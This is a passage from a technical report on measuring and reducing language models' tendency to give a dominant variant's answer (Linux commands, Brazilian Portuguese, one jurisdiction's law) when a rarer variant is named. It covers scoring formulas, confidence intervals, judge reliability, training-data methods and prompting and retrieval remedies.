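| Rare variant named | "on FreeBSD" | `sed -i '' 's/a/b/' file` |
| Rare variant named, rule stated | "on FreeBSD, where `-i` needs a separate backup suffix and `''` means no backup" | `sed -i '' 's/a/b/' file` |
| Invented variant, rule stated | "on Velnix, where `-i` needs a separate backup suffix and `none` means no backup" | `sed -i none 's/a/b/' file` |

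The last two prompts help separate interference from sparse knowledge. Both state a rule in nearly identical wording, so they differ mainly in that FreeBSD appears in the training data and Velnix doesn't. Doyle and Tucker compared real minority rules with invented ones in the same way. A quick search of an open collection will show whether the invented name is already in use.

The model should run with the settings its users have. Researchers sometimes lower the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, to make results more stable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it can change the score itself. In one of his examples, a model averages 67% on true-or-false questions at normal temperature and 75% at zero, where it always picks the most likely token. In a test of the pull, a temperature of zero could instead lower the score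 for the rare variant, because a FreeBSD command that the model gives less than half the time might never appear.

### Scoring the answers

Each answer goes into one of three groups: the dominant variant's answer, the rare variant's answer, or anything else. The main scores are:

default share = dominant answers ÷ (dominant answers + rare answers), with no cue

override rate = dominant answers ÷ all answers, with the rare variant named

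reverse override rate = rare answers ÷ all answers, with the dominant variant named

asymmetry = override rate − reverse override rate

directed share = dominant answers ÷ all wrong answers, with the rare variant named

The default share leaves out answers that cover both variants or ask which one the user has. Researchers should report those answers separately, because excluding them can change the result. When Wang and Suresh added no system prompt, the four American models assumed American law in 29.2% of their answers to English prompts, but in 95.9% of the answers that committed to a single country.

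The asymmetry is a better measure of the pull than the override rate alone. A model that simply confused the two systems would give FreeBSD commands to Linux users about as often as it gave Linux commands to FreeBSD users, so its asymmetry would be near zero.

Drift needs longer conversations, with the cue in the first message only and a diverging item in every turn. If *y*ₜ is the share of dominant answers at turn *t*, and *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages, then:

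drift per turn = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y*ₜ − *ȳ*) ÷ Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

This is the slope of the straight line that best fits the shares. Every conversation should have the same number of turns, and the order of the questions should vary so that harder questions don't cluster at the end. Running the same conversations with the dominant variant named shows whether the model drifts towards it or just becomes less consistent.

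### A hypothetical example

Suppose a researcher tests a model on 200 diverging items and gets these invented results:

| Condition | Dominant answer | Rare answer | Invented variant's answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 150 | 10 | – | 40 |
| Dominant variant named | 185 | 5 | – | 10 |
| Rare variant named | 60 | 120 | – | 20 |
| Rare variant named, rule stated | 24 | 168 | – | 8 |
| Invented variant, rule stated | 10 | 2 | 180 | 8 |

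The default share is 150 ÷ 160, or 94%. The override rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%, and the reverse override rate is 5 ÷ 200, or 2.5%, so the asymmetry is 27.5 percentage points. The model makes 80 errors about the rare variant, and 60 of them match the dominant one, so the directed share is 75%.

These counts also give *R*, the relative hallucination rate from *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. The model gives the dominant answer to 30% of the rare prompts and 92.5% of the dominant ones, so *R* is 0.30 ÷ 0.925, or 0.32.

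Stating the rule cuts the overrides from 60 to 24. The 36 that disappear could come from sparse knowledge, or from a recall failure that the reminder fixes. The other 24 can't come from not knowing the rule, because the prompt contains it. With the invented variant, the model reverts to the dominant answer 10 times under the same conditions. The difference of 7 percentage points suggests that FreeBSD's association with Linux causes some of the overrides.

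To measure drift, suppose the researcher also runs 50 conversations of five turns each. The model gives the dominant answer in 5 of them at the first turn, then in 7, 8, 12 and 13 at the following turns. The share rises from 10% to 26%, and the drift is 4.2 percentage points per turn.

### How many directed errors would occur by chance?

Some errors will match the dominant variant's answer by chance. Suppose each multiple-choice question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, one of which is the dominant variant's. A model that chose among the wrong answers at random would pick the dominant variant's in about a third of its errors, or about 27 out of 80. Getting 60 out of 80 by chance would be almost impossible.

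But models don't choose wrong answers at random, and open questions have no fixed number of wrong answers. To estimate how often a model would guess the Linux command just because the systems are similar, the researcher can ask the same questions about an invented system, describing it as Unix-like but leaving out its rule so that the model has to guess.

If the model gives the Linux command in 40% of these answers, a directed share of 75% is well above what guessing would produce. If it does so in 80%, guessing could explain the whole result, and evidence for interference would have to come from the prompts that state the rule.

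The errors in the other direction are a weaker baseline. In the example, 5 of the 15 errors (33%) about the dominant variant follow the rare one. With so few errors, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 58%.

### Putting a range on the result

A different set of 200 items would have given slightly different scores. A *95% confidence interval* shows roughly how much the scores could vary. If the test were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value.

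Since both named prompts use the same items, the interval for the asymmetry should be *paired*. For each item, the researcher calculates a difference *d*. It is 1 if the model made only an override, −1 if it made only a reverse override, and 0 if it made both or neither. Miller's formula for the standard error is then:

SE = √(Σ(*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)² ÷ (*n*(*n* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of items and *d̄* is the average difference. Suppose two of the five reverse overrides occurred on items that also had an override. Then *d* is 1 for 58 items, −1 for 3 and 0 for 139. The average is 0.275 and the standard error is 0.034. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average, from 20.8 to 34.2 percentage points. Halving its width would take about 800 items.

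Pairing makes little difference here because reverse overrides are rare. It helps more when comparing two models on the same items, since both usually do badly on the same ones. In one of Miller's examples, where the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a third. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the method to more than two models.

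The formula assumes that the items are independent. If the 200 items are really 50 rules with four wordings each, a model that has learned the wrong rule may fail all four wordings. In the worst case the test has only 50 independent items, and the correct interval is about twice as wide. Miller's *clustered* standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

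clustered SE = (1 ÷ *n*) × √(Σ over groups of (sum of *d*ᵢ − *d̄* within the group)²)

On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. Repeated answers to the same item also form a cluster, so a researcher who samples several should average them before calculating the standard error. If difficulty is spread evenly across the items, running each one twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. After a few repetitions, time is better spent writing new items. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, calculates paired and clustered confidence intervals from a table of results for each item.

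Small tests need a different method. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores. With 100 questions, standard 95% intervals for a single score contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The standard method fails completely when the score is 0% or 100%. If a model makes no overrides in 20 items, the interval has no width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. The *Wilson interval*, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single percentage, is 0 to 16% in this case. For the directed share in the example, it is 64 to 83%.

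*R* is a ratio of two percentages, so neither method applies directly. Bowyer and colleagues handle such scores by simulation. The researcher draws thousands of plausible values for each percentage from a *beta distribution*, a curve that shows which true rates fit the observed counts. Dividing one percentage by the other in each draw gives a range for *R*, here about 0.26 to 0.40, though this simple version ignores the pairing.

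### Testing probabilities instead of answers

When a model's token probabilities are available, a researcher can compare two candidate answers without generating any text. Nayeem and Rafiei did this with their matched American and British sentences, which had equal numbers of tokens.

Equal token counts matter because there are two ways to score a sentence, and they can disagree when the counts differ. Suppose the common spelling is one token with a log-probability of −4, and the rare spelling is two tokens with log-probabilities of −4 and −0.1. The second half of a split word is often easy to predict from the first. If the rest of the sentence is four tokens with a total of −6, the scores are:

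| Sentence | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common spelling | 5 | −10.0 | −2.00 |
| Rare spelling | 6 | −10.1 | −1.68 |

The common spelling has the higher total, but the rare one has the higher average. Totals tend to be lower for forms that the tokenizer splits into more pieces, while averages can be higher. When both sentences have the same number of tokens, both methods always give the same sentence the higher score.

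Commands usually can't meet this condition, since the FreeBSD version is longer. But the same two answers can appear after prompts with and without the cue, which allows another comparison:

cue weight = odds of the rare answer with the cue ÷ odds of the rare answer without it

The odds here are the rare answer's total probability divided by the dominant answer's. Suppose the Linux command is 20 times as probable as the FreeBSD one when the prompt names no system, and half as probable when the prompt names FreeBSD. The cue raises the odds from 1/20 to 2, a factor of 40, so its weight is 40. Any advantage one command gets from its length affects both odds equally and cancels out. A weight of 40 is very low for a cue as exact as "on FreeBSD".

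Probability tests remove the randomness of sampling and can detect a pull too weak to change the answer. Their main limitation is that they score only one exact wording. For example, a model might prefer to write FreeBSD's empty suffix with double quotation marks, and the test would miss it. Probability tests also work poorly for models that reason before answering, because the reasoning changes the probabilities.

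### Who should judge the answers?

The best way to score commands is to run each one on both FreeBSD and Linux and check the resulting files. A command meant for FreeBSD that works only on Linux is a directed error. If it works on neither, it may be a blend or an invention. For an invented system, the researcher can run the commands through a short script that imitates the stated rule.

A person or a model has to read dialects and legal answers to score them. Ferreira and colleagues compared several kinds of judge for Portuguese. Two language experts scored 200 replies from 12 models on a scale from 0 (Brazilian) to 10 (European), and about 88% of the replies were usable. The table shows how closely each method agreed with the experts, using the best version of each model judge. *Weighted kappa* is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, and it penalizes large disagreements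 much more than small ones.

| Judge | Weighted kappa | Average difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts, compared with each other | 0.69 | 2.07 |
| PeroVaz classifier | 0.42 | 2.43 |
| PtBrVId classifier | 0.57 | 2.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.78 | 1.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 1.58 |

Gemini agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. This could happen if Gemini was compared with their combined scores, which would contain less individual error than either expert's own. The sample may also have made agreement easier, because a third of the replies responded to a request for Brazilian Portuguese and another third to a request for European Portuguese, so many were probably clear cases. Blends are the hardest replies to judge, and a judge's agreement with experts on those could be lower than its overall kappa.

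A single agreement figure also doesn't show the direction of a judge's mistakes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, compared a model judge with people who had the official answers and the relevant legal texts. They agreed in 88.3% of cases. The judge rejected an answer that people accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that people rejected in 0.9%. Measured accuracy would have been 62% according to the judge and 72% according to people.

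Even a judge without such a bias can make the pull look weaker than it is. Suppose a judge detects 90% of overrides and also mislabels 5% of all other answers as overrides. A true rate of 30% would then appear as 30.5%, but a true rate of 2.5% would appear as 7.1%. The asymmetry would shrink from 27.5 points to 23.4. If people check a sample of the judge's labels, the researcher can correct for this:

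true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The check should cover each prompt condition separately, because a judge may make more mistakes about the rare variant.

### When the judge has the same pull

A model judge may have learned from the same unequal data as the model it is judging. If it treats `sed -i 's/a/b/' file` as valid on every system, it will mark overrides as correct and may reject the correct FreeBSD command. Wang and Suresh used human annotators to label answers because a model could reintroduce the bias they were trying to measure. The two annotators didn't always agree, and the ordinary kappa between them was 0.78.

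Giving the judge the correct answer doesn't always solve the problem. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, asked 13 models to grade answers against a reference answer. They then replaced the reference, so that answers matching the new one should have counted as correct. On science questions with a randomly chosen replacement, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges' main error was rejecting answers that matched the new reference. When the replacement agreed with what the judge already believed, accuracy barely fell.

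The problem should usually be smaller in a test of variants, because a FreeBSD command is a much less strange reference than a random wrong answer. Plausible replacements did cause smaller drops than random ones, and GPT-5 lost only about 2 points even with random ones. Thinking also reduced the drop, from 49 points to 14 for Qwen3 30B on the science questions. Instructions were less effective, and GPT-4o still dropped 34 points with the most successful prompt.

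A researcher can reduce the risk by giving the judge both variants' answers, unlabeled, and asking which one the model's answer matches, so that the judge doesn't have to decide which is correct. Before the real test, the judge should also label some answers whose variant is already known, and it isn't suitable if it often rejects working FreeBSD commands.

Long legal answers are harder to check. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), a model's grades for written judgments in a Polish procurement-law exam differed substantially from those of human examiners. For such answers, it may be safer to have a model identify only which country's or state's rule the answer applies, and have lawyers grade the reasoning.

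### Other sources of misleading results

Each variant needs its own score, because an average over all users can hide a strong pull. In the example, the model is right 92.5% of the time about the dominant variant and 60% of the time about the rare one. If 5% of questions concern the rare variant, the model's overall accuracy is 90.9%. Correcting every override would raise accuracy on the rare variant to 90% but overall accuracy by only 1.5 points.

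An answer that is valid in both variants doesn't show that the model knows the rare one. For example, a model asked to edit a file on FreeBSD might give `sed -i.bak` and then delete the backup. This is correct, but it also works on Linux, so the model may not know the FreeBSD rule. Researchers should count such answers separately and make the question more specific if there are many.

Two legal rules can lead to the same result. Kuzma argues in *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI* that grading only the conclusion hides whether the argument is valid in the relevant jurisdiction. Researchers can choose facts for which each rule gives a different result, as in the Taiwanese inheritance question, and can also ask the model to name the rule it applied.

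The source of the items can also favor the dominant variant. A researcher who starts with the Linux manual and looks up the FreeBSD equivalents will miss tasks that only FreeBSD users have. Taking half the items from each system's documentation avoids this. Discarding questions on which leading models disagree may also remove the ones where the pull is strongest.

Finally, a model may have seen the test questions during training. Xu and colleagues searched three large text collections for questions from 24 widely used tests and found notable overlap for 12 of them. In most of the matches they examined, the correct answer appeared alongside the question. A FreeBSD question copied from a popular forum thread may therefore measure how well the model has memorized that thread, making the pull look weaker than it is for ordinary questions. Searching an open text collection for each question before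 the test, and rewriting any that appear there, reduces this risk.

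## Which changes in training reduce it?

Developers can try to reduce these replacements when they choose the training text, label it or tune the finished model. Experiments support several of these methods, but most of the experiments measured general quality or factual recall. Only a few checked whether a model gives the rare variant's answer when the prompt calls for it.

### Sampling the rare variant more often

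The simplest change is to show the model more text about the rare variant. Developers of multilingual models often do this by drawing text in proportion to *q*ᵃ, where *q* is a variant's natural share of the data and *a* is a number between 0 and 1:

share in training = *q*ᵃ ÷ (sum of *q*ᵃ over all variants)

Setting *a* to 1 leaves the shares unchanged, and setting it to 0 gives every variant the same share. Researchers call this *temperature sampling*, but it is separate from the temperature setting for a model's answers.

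Suppose 99% of the text is about Linux and 1% about FreeBSD, and *a* is 0.3. Raising each share to the power *a* turns 0.99 into 0.997 and 0.01 into 0.251. Dividing each by their sum gives 79.9% and 20.1%, so the ratio of Linux to FreeBSD falls from 99:1 to about 4:1.

Weak cues can then outweigh the majority more easily. If the majority is 4 to 1, the earlier hint about `/usr/local/etc`, which favors FreeBSD by 20 to 1, makes the odds 5 to 1 for FreeBSD.

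The model also has more reason to learn the cue. If the cue settles which command is right, a model that ignores it can do no better than predict the two commands at their training shares. Its average loss, in bits, is then:

loss from ignoring the cue = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

Ignoring the word "FreeBSD" adds 0.08 bits per question to the model's loss when FreeBSD's share is 1%, and 0.72 bits, about nine times as much, when resampling raises the share to 20%.

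Training more often on the rare variant means repeating its text. If the collection holds 100 billion tokens and the training run is equally long, the model trains on the FreeBSD text about 20 times and never trains on some 19 billion tokens of the Linux text. It learns less from each repetition, and it may learn to recite a passage without learning the rule in it. The model's default answer also shifts. When its answers are sampled, it might give the FreeBSD command in one of every five answers to a question that names no system, even if only one user in 100 has FreeBSD.

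### A threshold below which models learn almost nothing

A small increase in the share of training text given to rare material may have no effect. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10 to 25% of its training text, and its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. With 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies, accuracy rose from almost zero when biographies made up 30% of the text to 80% when they made up 40%.

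Longer training barely helped. At a share of 20%, the smaller model still recalled almost none of the biographies after training on each one about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack, because its capacity is limited and training fills it with whatever reduces the total loss most. Learning a rarely mentioned fact reduces the loss only slightly, so general patterns of web text take up the capacity. In their experiments, the minimum frequency at which a model learned a fact was proportional to 1 ÷ *M*^1.15, where *M* is the number of parameters. By that formula, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Three families of open models showed a similar relationship on questions about Wikipedia topics, with page views as a proxy for frequency.

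These percentages aren't targets for FreeBSD. The models were tiny and had to store a huge number of unrelated biographies. The theory also assumes that the two kinds of text share no information, but most of what a model learns about Linux is also true of FreeBSD. Storing only the differences might therefore take little capacity. The experiment measured recall, not overrides, because there was no better-known answer that could replace a person's birth city.

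Raising the share of biographies to 30% lowered the 410-million-parameter model's scores on general tests by about 2 points, and the model still recalled almost none of the biographies. Gu and colleagues got better results by removing some of the biographies. When they kept only a quarter, accuracy reached 23.5%, apparently measured over the full set, which would mean the model had learned nearly every biography it saw. Keeping 56% raised accuracy to 39.8%, but keeping 62.5% dropped it to almost zero because each biography then appeared too rarely.

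They also tried restating facts in a compact form by adding short entries, with only a name, a birth date and an occupation, to real Wikipedia biographies while holding the biographies' total share at 10%. When the entries were 30% as long as the original text, the model learned 20 times as many facts. The equivalent for FreeBSD would be a short list of its differences from Linux, which would repeat the rule about `sed -i` far more often than the same amount of forum text.

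Dahiya and Blondin's experiment with repeated names is still the best evidence on how data share affects directed errors. In it, a 5% share of exceptions was enough for the model to learn them.

### Finding text that really is in the rare variant

Developers can increase a rare variant's share of the training data only if they can find and identify text written in it. For European Portuguese, Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Fine PT-PT Web*, started with 411 terabytes of archived web pages from 1997 to 2024 and ended with 41 billion tokens. They removed pages from Brazil's `.br` domain but didn't limit the collection to Portugal's `.pt`, because much European Portuguese appears on other domains.

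Some Brazilian text got through. One classifier labeled 13.6% of the finished collection Brazilian, and another, PeroVaz, labeled 17.1%. PeroVaz had the lowest weighted kappa of the judges that Ferreira and colleagues compared with language experts, so the true figure is uncertain. Sampling the collection more heavily also adds more Brazilian text to training. If 15% of the collection is Brazilian and the collection makes up 20% of the training data, its European Portuguese makes up only 17% of that data.

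Vinagre and colleagues also checked for recitation by giving models the first half of each of 1,000 documents from the collection and counting how many words of the second half each model reproduced before it diverged. AMALIA, which had trained on an early version of the collection, averaged 0.70 words, the same as the model its developers built it from. But the researchers had already removed near-duplicates, so the result doesn't show the effect of repeating a document 20 times in training.

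### Labeling text by source or variety

Developers can put a *tag* before every document, such as its web address or the name of the variant. A page of FreeBSD documentation may name the system once and then give 20 commands, and a fragment of a script may not name it at all. With tags, FreeBSD's commands regularly follow the same few words, which rarely come before Linux's. Attending to the tag lowers the model's loss wherever the two systems differ, so the model learns to rely on it. The tag also adds distinguishing words to text that the variants otherwise share, which should reduce overshadowing.

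But users don't type such tags. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) therefore placed the website's address before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model, trained on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten general tests, the same as an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged only 50.3% when the prompts had none.

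Replacing each address with a random string worked just as well, so the benefit came from grouping documents by source. For variants, the wording of the label probably matters, because a user who writes "on FreeBSD" can't select a group labeled with a random string.

A web address in the prompt still affected the finished model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with a trivia site's address and 53.6% when the prompt began with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues worked only with English and didn't test competing variants.

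Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, came much closer to measuring the pull. A model asked when the school year starts may answer "September", which is right in the United States but wrong in Australia. They trained models from scratch on news articles, with or without the web address, country and continent before each article. They then tested the models on 1,700 multiple-choice questions, each asked once for each of two countries with different answers. A model passed a question if it ranked the named country's answer above the other country's both times.

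| Model size | Trained without tags | Trained with tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion parameters | 21.36% | 24.13% |

All the models in the table received the country in the prompt, so the small gain within each row comes from the tags in pretraining. The larger model without tags did far better than the smaller one with them, and even the best model failed three quarters of the questions. Some of those failures must come from sparse knowledge, because passing requires some knowledge of both countries.

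Mukherjee and colleagues also report accuracy gains of 6.7 and 9.2 points on these questions for a tagged model over an untagged one. Only the tagged model received the country, so much of the gain may come from the prompt.

Tags can also help in fine-tuning. Barmandah (2025), in *Saudi-Dialect-ALLaM*, tuned an Arabic model on synthetic instructions and replies in two Saudi dialects, Hijazi and Najdi. One version put the dialect's name before each instruction, and the other had no tag. A classifier then judged new replies.

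| Model | Replies labeled Gulf Arabic | Average probability of standard Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 47.97% | 32.63% |
| Tuned without tags | 80.50% | 9.26% |
| Tuned with tags | 84.21% | 6.21% |

Training on dialect data added 33 points to the share of replies in Gulf Arabic, while the tag added 4. Native speakers also saw little difference from the tags, rating the dialect 66.9% correct without them and 68.8% with them. But the classifier recognizes only Gulf Arabic as a whole, so it couldn't detect whether a tag for Hijazi produced Hijazi or Najdi. Tags should help most with that distinction.

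### AMALIA and Gervásio

Developers in Portugal built two models for European Portuguese in very different ways. On Ferreira and colleagues' scale from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European), AMALIA scored 91.2 and the 8-billion-parameter Gervásio 12.7 when the prompt specified neither variety.

*AMALIA Technical Report* (Simplício, Vinagre and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMALIA was built from EuroLLM 9B, a model for European languages. In the last phase of pretraining, AMALIA's developers added 5.8 billion tokens of archived European Portuguese to about 101 billion tokens of other text, only about 5% of the total. They then tuned the model on instructions and answers, with at least 17% of the tokens from Portuguese datasets. They produced most of that Portuguese material with a translation model for European Portuguese and with Gemma 3 27B. Finally, they applied DPO on 478,000 pairs of better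 and worse answers.

Lopes, Magalhães and Semedo (2024), in *GlórIA*, pretrained a model on 35 billion tokens of European Portuguese. It predicted Portuguese text better than existing open models, but this is a test of general quality and doesn't show whether the model replaces European variants with Brazilian ones less often.

Gervásio's developers only fine-tuned models that were already trained. For the first version, Santos, Silva and colleagues machine-translated five sets of English exercises into Portuguese and trained Llama 2 7B on about 83 million tokens of them (*Advancing Generative AI for Portuguese with Open Decoder Gervásio PT*, 2024). The exercises included rating how similar two sentences are and answering yes-or-no questions about a passage. The 8-billion-parameter version starts from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its training data also includes more multiple-choice questions, selected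 Wikipedia text and a list of proverbs, according to the University of Lisbon's *Gervásio 8B PTPT*.

This tuning had no visible effect on the pull toward Brazilian Portuguese. Gervásio scored 12.7 without a request for European Portuguese, almost the same as the original Llama's 12.6, and 46.6 with one, compared with Llama's 47.7. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the data and scale of pretraining are critical. The 70-billion-parameter Gervásio did somewhat better on request, scoring 75.2 compared with 67.8 for Llama 3.3 70B.

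The comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining, though, because AMALIA started from a better model. In an earlier version of the test, with European Portuguese requested, that model, EuroLLM 9B, already scored 70.5, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 27.8. AMALIA reached 91.3 after instruction tuning and 95.9 after DPO. The rise from 70.5 to 91.3 combines the effects of the extra pretraining and the instruction tuning, which Simplício and colleagues' scores don't separate.

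The models were also tuned on different kinds of data. Gervásio learned only from the answers in its training examples, and answers to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions contain hardly any words that differ between Portugal and Brazil. The Saudi model learned from full replies in dialect, and about 4,400 of them were enough to change its output. Gervásio's result is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

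AMALIA still chooses some Brazilian words. Simplício and colleagues wrote 70 European Portuguese sentences, each with a gap and two options, such as *comboios* (European) and *trem* (Brazilian) in a sentence about a train station. AMALIA chose the European word 71.4% of the time after instruction tuning and 67.1% after DPO, a difference of three answers. EuroLLM scored 58.6% and Gervásio 30.0%. But Gemma 3 12B, which writes European Portuguese well on request, scored 21.4%, so something other than the pull toward Brazilian Portuguese, perhaps the order of the options, must affect these scores.

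AMALIA's training replaced a bias toward Brazilian Portuguese with one toward European Portuguese, so the model only partly follows requests for Brazilian Portuguese. This hardly matters in a Portuguese school, but a service for both Portugal and Brazil would need a model that writes either variety on request.

### Examples that differ only in the variant

Developers can teach the cue itself in post-training with *contrast pairs*, which are pairs of examples that are identical except for the variant and the answer. For example, one asks how to edit a file in place on Ubuntu and gives the GNU command, and the other asks the same about FreeBSD and gives the FreeBSD command. A model that ignores the operating system's name gets one of the two wrong, however well it has learned `sed`. Ignoring the cue in these pairs adds one bit of loss per question by the earlier formula, 12 times as much as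 at the natural ratio of 99 to 1.

The training data needs both halves, because a model trained on only the FreeBSD half can fit every example by giving FreeBSD commands to everyone. The mix should also include some shared items to prevent overcorrection.

The same idea works for preference tuning. The developer marks the FreeBSD command as better than the GNU one for the FreeBSD question, and the GNU command as better for the Ubuntu question, so neither command is preferred overall. With DPO, the Ubuntu pair is risky because training on it lowers the probability of a FreeBSD command that is already improbable there. Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect could then raise the probability of the GNU command, and some of that increase could carry over to the nearly identical FreeBSD question.

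Preference data can also be balanced more loosely, by including enough examples in the rare variant. Simplício and colleagues found that their first attempts at DPO weakened some of AMALIA's Portuguese skills, so they added 180,000 Portuguese pairs. The rejected answers in those pairs came from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, so the two answers probably differed much more in quality than in variety of Portuguese. AMALIA's score for using European Portuguese when asked rose during DPO, but the developers changed many other things in the same stage.

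### Training on several human answers

When people give different answers, developers often keep only the most common one. Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025), in *Learning to vary*, tested what is lost by doing this. They used 55 short texts in which about 40 people had guessed each next word, and tuned Mistral 7B in three ways. They compared the model's guesses with people's on a scale where 0 means identical proportions and 1 means no overlap.

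| Training data | Distance from human answers |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.812 |
| The word in the original text | 0.805 |
| The most common human answer | 0.563 |
| All the human answers | 0.499 |
| Two groups of people, compared with each other | 0.443 |

Most of the improvement came from the majority answer alone, and keeping the other answers brought the model even closer. For GPT-2, a much smaller model, the other answers made almost no difference (0.556 and 0.550).

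This result is evidence about which variant a model writes when the prompt doesn't indicate one. If 80 people in 100 would write the Linux command and 20 the FreeBSD one, training data that keeps only the majority answer contains no FreeBSD commands. Keeping all the answers preserves the rare command but doesn't teach the model when to use it. The method also made Mistral less accurate on factual questions with a single correct answer, and a `sed` question has a single correct answer once it names the system. Developers could avoid this loss of accuracy by keeping several answers only for prompts that don't indicate a variant.

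### Which practices have the best evidence?

Tuning on full replies in the rare variant has the strongest evidence. In Barmandah's Saudi experiment, it greatly reduced how often the dominant variety appeared where a dialect was wanted. The data was synthetic and private, but native speakers also rated the tuned models far above two untuned models from other developers. AMALIA's scores on prompts that request the rare variant also suggest that this tuning helps, though they include the effect of extra pretraining.

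Tags in pretraining rank second. Mukherjee and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison and directly measured whether answers switch, but the gain was under 3 points. A larger data share ranks third. There is strong evidence that it improves recall, but the only evidence that it reduces directed errors comes from Dahiya and Blondin's artificial tasks.

Balanced preference data is fourth because AMALIA's developers changed too much at once to isolate its effect. Training on several human answers is fifth because it affects defaults and can lower accuracy when only one answer is right. Contrast pairs come last because the evidence for them is an argument about training loss, not a measured drop in overrides. They are easy to write, though, for a pair such as Linux and FreeBSD, where a developer can check every command by running it.

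## What helps when the model is already trained?

Anyone using a trained model can name the variant they want, state its rules, supply its documentation and check the model's answer. People who run the model themselves can also change how the software picks tokens or edit the model's internal state.

### Naming the variant and stating its rules

Naming the variant in a few words was enough to get European Portuguese from Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, but not from Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B. Ferreira and colleagues named it only once per conversation, so they didn't test whether repeating the name prevents drift. Repeating it probably helps, because it puts the cue near the next answer. An application can add the name to every message automatically. A wrong command left in the conversation works against the cue, so it is also worth deleting.

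Naming a variant in the prompt helps only if the model can recall how that variant behaves. One user in the thread *What to do, if chatgpt gives a wrong answer* told ChatGPT to rely on FreeBSD's handbook, but that is only a longer cue unless ChatGPT opens the handbook. A prompt can instead state the rule, as in "On FreeBSD, where `-i` needs a separate backup suffix".

Prompts work better when they state the rule more completely. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to write short Python programs with 270 functions that library developers had changed, replaced or added after the models' training data ended. When the prompt gave only a brief description of the change, 74.64% of the programs made some use of the new version, and 42.55% of those ran. Adding the function's documentation raised these figures to 92.87% and 66.36%. The share of all programs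 that both used the new version and ran rose from roughly 32% to 62%.

Adding worked examples to the prompt has mixed results. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on groups of easily confused statutes and found that, with examples, the model missed fewer of the statutes that applied but more often chose similar ones that didn't.

If the prompt doesn't identify the variant, a clarifying question can help. Suppose 5% of people who ask about `sed` use FreeBSD, and a wrong command wastes ten minutes for each of those users. Always giving the Linux command then wastes an average of 30 seconds per person who asks, so a question that takes ten seconds to answer is worthwhile. If a wrong command wastes only ten seconds, the average loss is half a second, and the question takes more time than it saves. A programming assistant with access to the user's computer can run `uname`, which prints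 the system's name, instead of asking.

### Retrieving the rare variant's documents

In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then read a rule that it never learned or can't recall.

Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, tested this on about 3,700 questions about unemployment insurance in different American states. Retrieval from a collection of state law raised the models' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both wrong and missing answers, by 0.18, but the best of the five models, all from 2024, was still 68% accurate. In one error, Gemini gave the threshold for being an employer as 20 days in Colorado and 20 weeks under federal law, although both statutes set it, in almost the same words, at employing a person on 20 days, each in a different week.

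Retrieval can fail because the search returns the wrong pages or because the model doesn't follow the right ones. *StrucChunk* (2026) cites earlier research on commercial legal tools in which failed searches accounted for about 40–50% of the errors. Better search alone would therefore leave about half of those errors.

### When the search returns the wrong variant

Search programs usually cut documents into short passages and convert each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A passage from the middle of a FreeBSD manual may not contain the word "FreeBSD", so its numbers can be close to those of a passage about Linux.

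Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets*, measured this kind of confusion between contracts. Their collection included nondisclosure agreements, which require people to keep information secret and often share nearly all their wording. In a pool of 362 documents, more than 95% of the retrieved passages came from the wrong document. For one question that named the company Evelozcity, the top result came from ROI Corporation's agreement.

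The 95% figure counts every passage in the results, so it can be high even when the right passage is among them. If an agreement contains 20 passages and the search returns 40, at least half must come from other documents.

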